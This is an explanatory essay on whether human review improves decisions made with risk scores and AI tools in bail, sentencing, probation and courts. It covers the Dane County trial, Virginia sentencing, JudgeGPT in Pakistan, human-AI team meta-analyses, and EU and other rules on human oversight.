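A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how risk scores affected a judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 cases in which the judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score a person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A further set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

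The judge disagreed with the formula's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula reaching the same answer independently.

The researchers wanted to find out whether the decisions improved, but they could not observe how people who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment still let them compare the two halves, because about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released this way.

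Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and N people in each half would commit no crime if released. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 commit no crime. With the score, the judge releases 680, of whom 550 commit none. The score therefore raises the number of unnecessary bail decisions from N − 560 to N − 550, an increase of ten whatever N is. It also cuts the number of released people who offend from 140 to 130, so the total number of mistakes is the same.

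In the real data, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to unnecessary bail, releases that led to a new crime, or the total number of mistakes.

The formula never decided a case alone, so for that comparison the researchers could only calculate a range. Suppose the formula would impose bail on 180 people whom the judge released, and 45 of them offended. The formula would then impose bail unnecessarily on the other 135. It would also release 120 people on whom the judge imposed bail, but we don't know how many of them would have offended. Even if none would have, the judge imposed bail unnecessarily on only 120 people, so the formula makes at least 15 more of these mistakes. We can't tell whether it would release more or fewer people who go on to offend.

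In Dane County, the formula alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no clear difference in missed offenders. Overall, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as releasing someone who offends. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs as the formula.

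These findings seem to conflict with the New York bail study, in which a model chose better than judges, but the New York researchers compared the model with judges who released the same number of people. In Dane County, the rules that turned scores into recommendations were stricter than the judge, and a higher cut-off for bail might have prevented some of the formula's mistakes. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was given only a few facts about each person, so its result is weak evidence about current models. The figures come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

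Their method also suggests that showing the judge the score only when several of the risk scores were high would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Selective override in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk* explains that the legislature wanted to offset this by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders. In the early 2000s, courts began to use a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Anyone who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, but the judge still chose the sentence.

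Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise very similar people just below and just above the risk cut-off for recommending an alternative sentence. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the system recommended one.

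Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for it with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. High-scoring defendants got longer sentences and low-scoring ones shorter sentences, but total imprisonment for nonviolent crimes did not change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

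People sometimes override a machine selectively, accepting its advice for some kinds of case and rejecting it for others. Young adults have high risk scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. Relative to older defendants, the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

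It would be unfair to count judges' overrides of the risk score as mistakes, because the score measures risk, not blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) estimates that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences, and it is a judgement call whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores. The researchers found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. An agency that lets people override a tool should therefore record how often they do so and who benefits.

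Judges also used a separate score for sex offenders in a way nobody had planned. The score could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. This explanation is a guess based partly on interviews, but the case shows why a trial needs to include the people who will use the tool.

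### Comparing the pair with the better partner

Many studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. This comparison can make the combination look successful even when the AI would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by a fairly large margin (g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores). But the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

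The result depended strongly on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One of the included studies used the same screen layout and the same kind of participants for different tasks, with an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
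| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, so they introduced more errors than they corrected when they overruled the AI. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 73%.

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer systems in a review that AI agents conduct and update. By October 26, 2026, it included 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples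 of their work. Still, the new review shares almost no studies with the old one, so finding the same pattern in both is fairly strong evidence for it.

People and AI sometimes perform better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a conventional planning program and a language model scored 0.534 on the study's measure of performance. Two other setups left out either the person or the language model, and the better one scored 0.484. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

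Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that these experiments may have differed in other ways. A reviewer is more likely to help if they have information the model lacks. A fitter who opens a pump gets new evidence about the bearing, while a manager who looks at the same vibration readings as the model can overrule it but usually has no extra information to justify doing so. In court, a judge can ask a burglar about a new job or a relapse that the risk score leaves out.

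### Judges with a chatbot

AI can also help a judge without predicting what a defendant will do. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a chatbot called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws for relevant passages. Its answers cite these passages so the judge can check them. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups.

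| Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Logins per judge, compared with no access | Prompts per judge, compared with no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | +56 | +212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | +10 | +25 |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law | | |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. It taught judges to check sources and to use the chatbot mainly for tasks such as summarising and improving text. Because judges were randomly assigned to courses, the difference in use between the two groups with access is strong evidence that the targeted course affected their use of the chatbot.

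Because court records give results only for whole districts, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received both JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. In the median district, this share was about 20%, which meant about 1,848 (6.3%) more resolved cases a year than with no such judges. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

The increase in resolved cases is less certain than the increase in use. If it came entirely from the 20% of judges with JudgeGPT, each of them would have had to resolve about 30% more cases, which is a lot for people who sent roughly five prompts a week. These judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or their districts may have improved for other reasons. The records also cover only one year after the training, and it will take several more years to see whether higher courts overturn more of these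 decisions.

The quality of written judgments did not seem to fall. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions with the order hidden. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers together agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time. But a language model may give higher ratings to text that another language model helped to write, so the appeal courts' rulings will be better evidence.

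In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the thinking by asking which decision was right, or by requesting reasons or an order with little guidance. These judges still signed their decisions, but a reader could not tell from the signature which parts the judge had thought through.

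### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes may also decline over time. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

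People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2025 with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those who used an ordinary one did 48% better on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

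A new probation officer who always sees OxRec's result before making their own judgement could have the same problem. The regular periods without AI that Bara recommends for office teams would help. Probation services would also need a way to tell officers what happened to the people they assessed, because practice without feedback may only make officers more confident.

### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

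*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, while others emphasise officials' discretion or demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably spot and correct a machine's mistakes.

According to Green, requiring human oversight can make things worse by reassuring the public and letting an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who should have noticed. A probation officer would be easy to blame for a wrong OxRec band, even though the officer had no way to see that programmers had swapped two formulas.

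Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights. Green does not want to ban all government algorithms or let machines decide alone.

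Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually do better than people alone. If the law requires a human decision anyway, imperfect review of a useful tool may still be better than deciding without it. This is a good defence of oversight where somebody has measured the improvement, but it doesn't help much in Dane County, where the score made no detectable difference.

Human oversight also gives a defendant someone who can listen and answer for the decision, but only if that person considers the case. Letting Louisiana's parole board hear prisoners with moderate TIGER ratings would achieve little if the board turned them all down without looking beyond the rating.

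Another reply is that institutions can plan for fallible overseers. In 2023, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed measures such as limiting overseers' terms, having groups make decisions and letting others review the results. This fits Green's demand for evidence, because an agency could test which of these arrangements catches the most mistakes.

A more awkward objection to Green's procedure is that an agency required to collect evidence and win public approval for every tool may keep relying on officials whose accuracy nobody has tested. No rule had required New York's bail judges, for example, to prove that their judgement worked. The procedure would be fairer if the agency also had to publish what it knew about its existing decisions.

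### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. People can then generally ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

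An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether the score counts as a decision therefore depends on how much it actually influences the lender, which the lender's records of refusals can help to show.

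Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending in other ways and tools that help judges research the facts and apply the law. The rules for these listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

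The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test and document them, manage their risks and design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

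They doubt that Article 14 puts the duty in the right place. It applies to the company that supplies the system, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it and depends partly on people's motivation and working conditions. Another article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but the supplier has the duty to enable them to be aware of the bias. The Dutch podcast is an example, because a warning from OxRec's developers would have had to compete with the probation services' own advice.

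Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that an official relied too much on a machine, a regulator usually needs to know the correct decision, but nobody can establish that for a judgement call. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that suppliers have to follow the evidence as it develops.

### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

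The probation services told the Inspectorate that the AI Act did not apply to OxRec because the program does not keep learning from new cases. The Inspectorate disagrees that continuous learning is necessary, and counts OxRec as AI because its developers derived its weights from data. It does not count STATIC-99R as AI, because people devised that instrument's scoring rules themselves.

This distinction makes little difference to the person being assessed, who gets a risk band either way. Officers agreed with the sex-offence instruments in 82% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. An agency could avoid the Act's requirements by choosing a cruder formula. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers automated decisions of any kind.

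*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concludes that OxRec is high-risk but legal, and that the ban on predicting crime from profiling does not cover it because the officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. OxRec's legality therefore depends on the officer's contribution, which is the situation Green warns about. The evidence that officers contribute enough consists of a few interviews and the 22% of cases in which they disagreed with the score.

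The Inspectorate, whose research ended before the 2026 amendments, said the services must meet most of the requirements by August 2, 2030. Public bodies have longer to comply for systems they already use. If the services substantially redesign OxRec before bringing it back, they could lose that extra time.

### Courts outside the EU

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, had rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the secret formula, and that it based his score on how other people had behaved.

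The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn judges that, for example, the formula is secret and some studies have raised concerns about racial bias. A judge who reads these warnings still doesn't know how much to discount a particular score. If the judge had other reasons for prison, it may be impossible to tell whether the score made the sentence longer.

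A stricter 2025 policy from India's Kerala High Court forbids district court judges to use AI to reach findings or decide a case. Pakistan's Supreme Court permits JudgeGPT but has told judges to verify its references and keep control of their decisions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of AI that it classes as high-impact. The Korean judiciary plans to use AI in sentencing and risk assessment, and whoever designs the system will have to decide whether judges should see a forecast before or after they form their own view.

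### What the rules assume about reviewers

| Rule | Assumption | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who takes part can correct the result | Dutch officers reviewed OxRec's results for years without exposing its faults |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who know about automation bias can resist it | Laux and Ruschemeier point to causes that awareness does not remove, such as the way an organisation works |
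| *State v. Loomis* | Judges who receive warnings will give the score a suitable weight | Virginia's judges gave the same score different weight for black and white defendants |
| Pakistan's guidance on JudgeGPT | Judges will keep control of their decisions | About a fifth of prompts handed over a substantial part of the thinking |

This evidence doesn't prove that the rules fail. Virginia's judges did not work under the *Loomis* warnings, for instance, and nobody has compared officers who learn about automation bias under Article 14 with officers who don't. But the rules mostly specify who must be present and what that person must know or be allowed to do. They contain much less about how many mistakes the person has to catch.

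A probation service could measure this with old case files. It might give officers a mix of 50 files with a deliberately wrong risk band and 200 with the right one, and use none of the results in real cases. If the officers corrected 15 of the wrong bands and changed 10 of the right ones, c would be 30% and o would be 5%. If the program was wrong in 20% of cases, their review would lower the error rate to 18%. The service would then know it needed to repair the program, because the officers would leave most of its mistakes in place.

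Courts could test whether judges notice errors by giving them case files altered to include a wrong risk band or someone else's conviction. This would not show whether the judges choose the right sentence.
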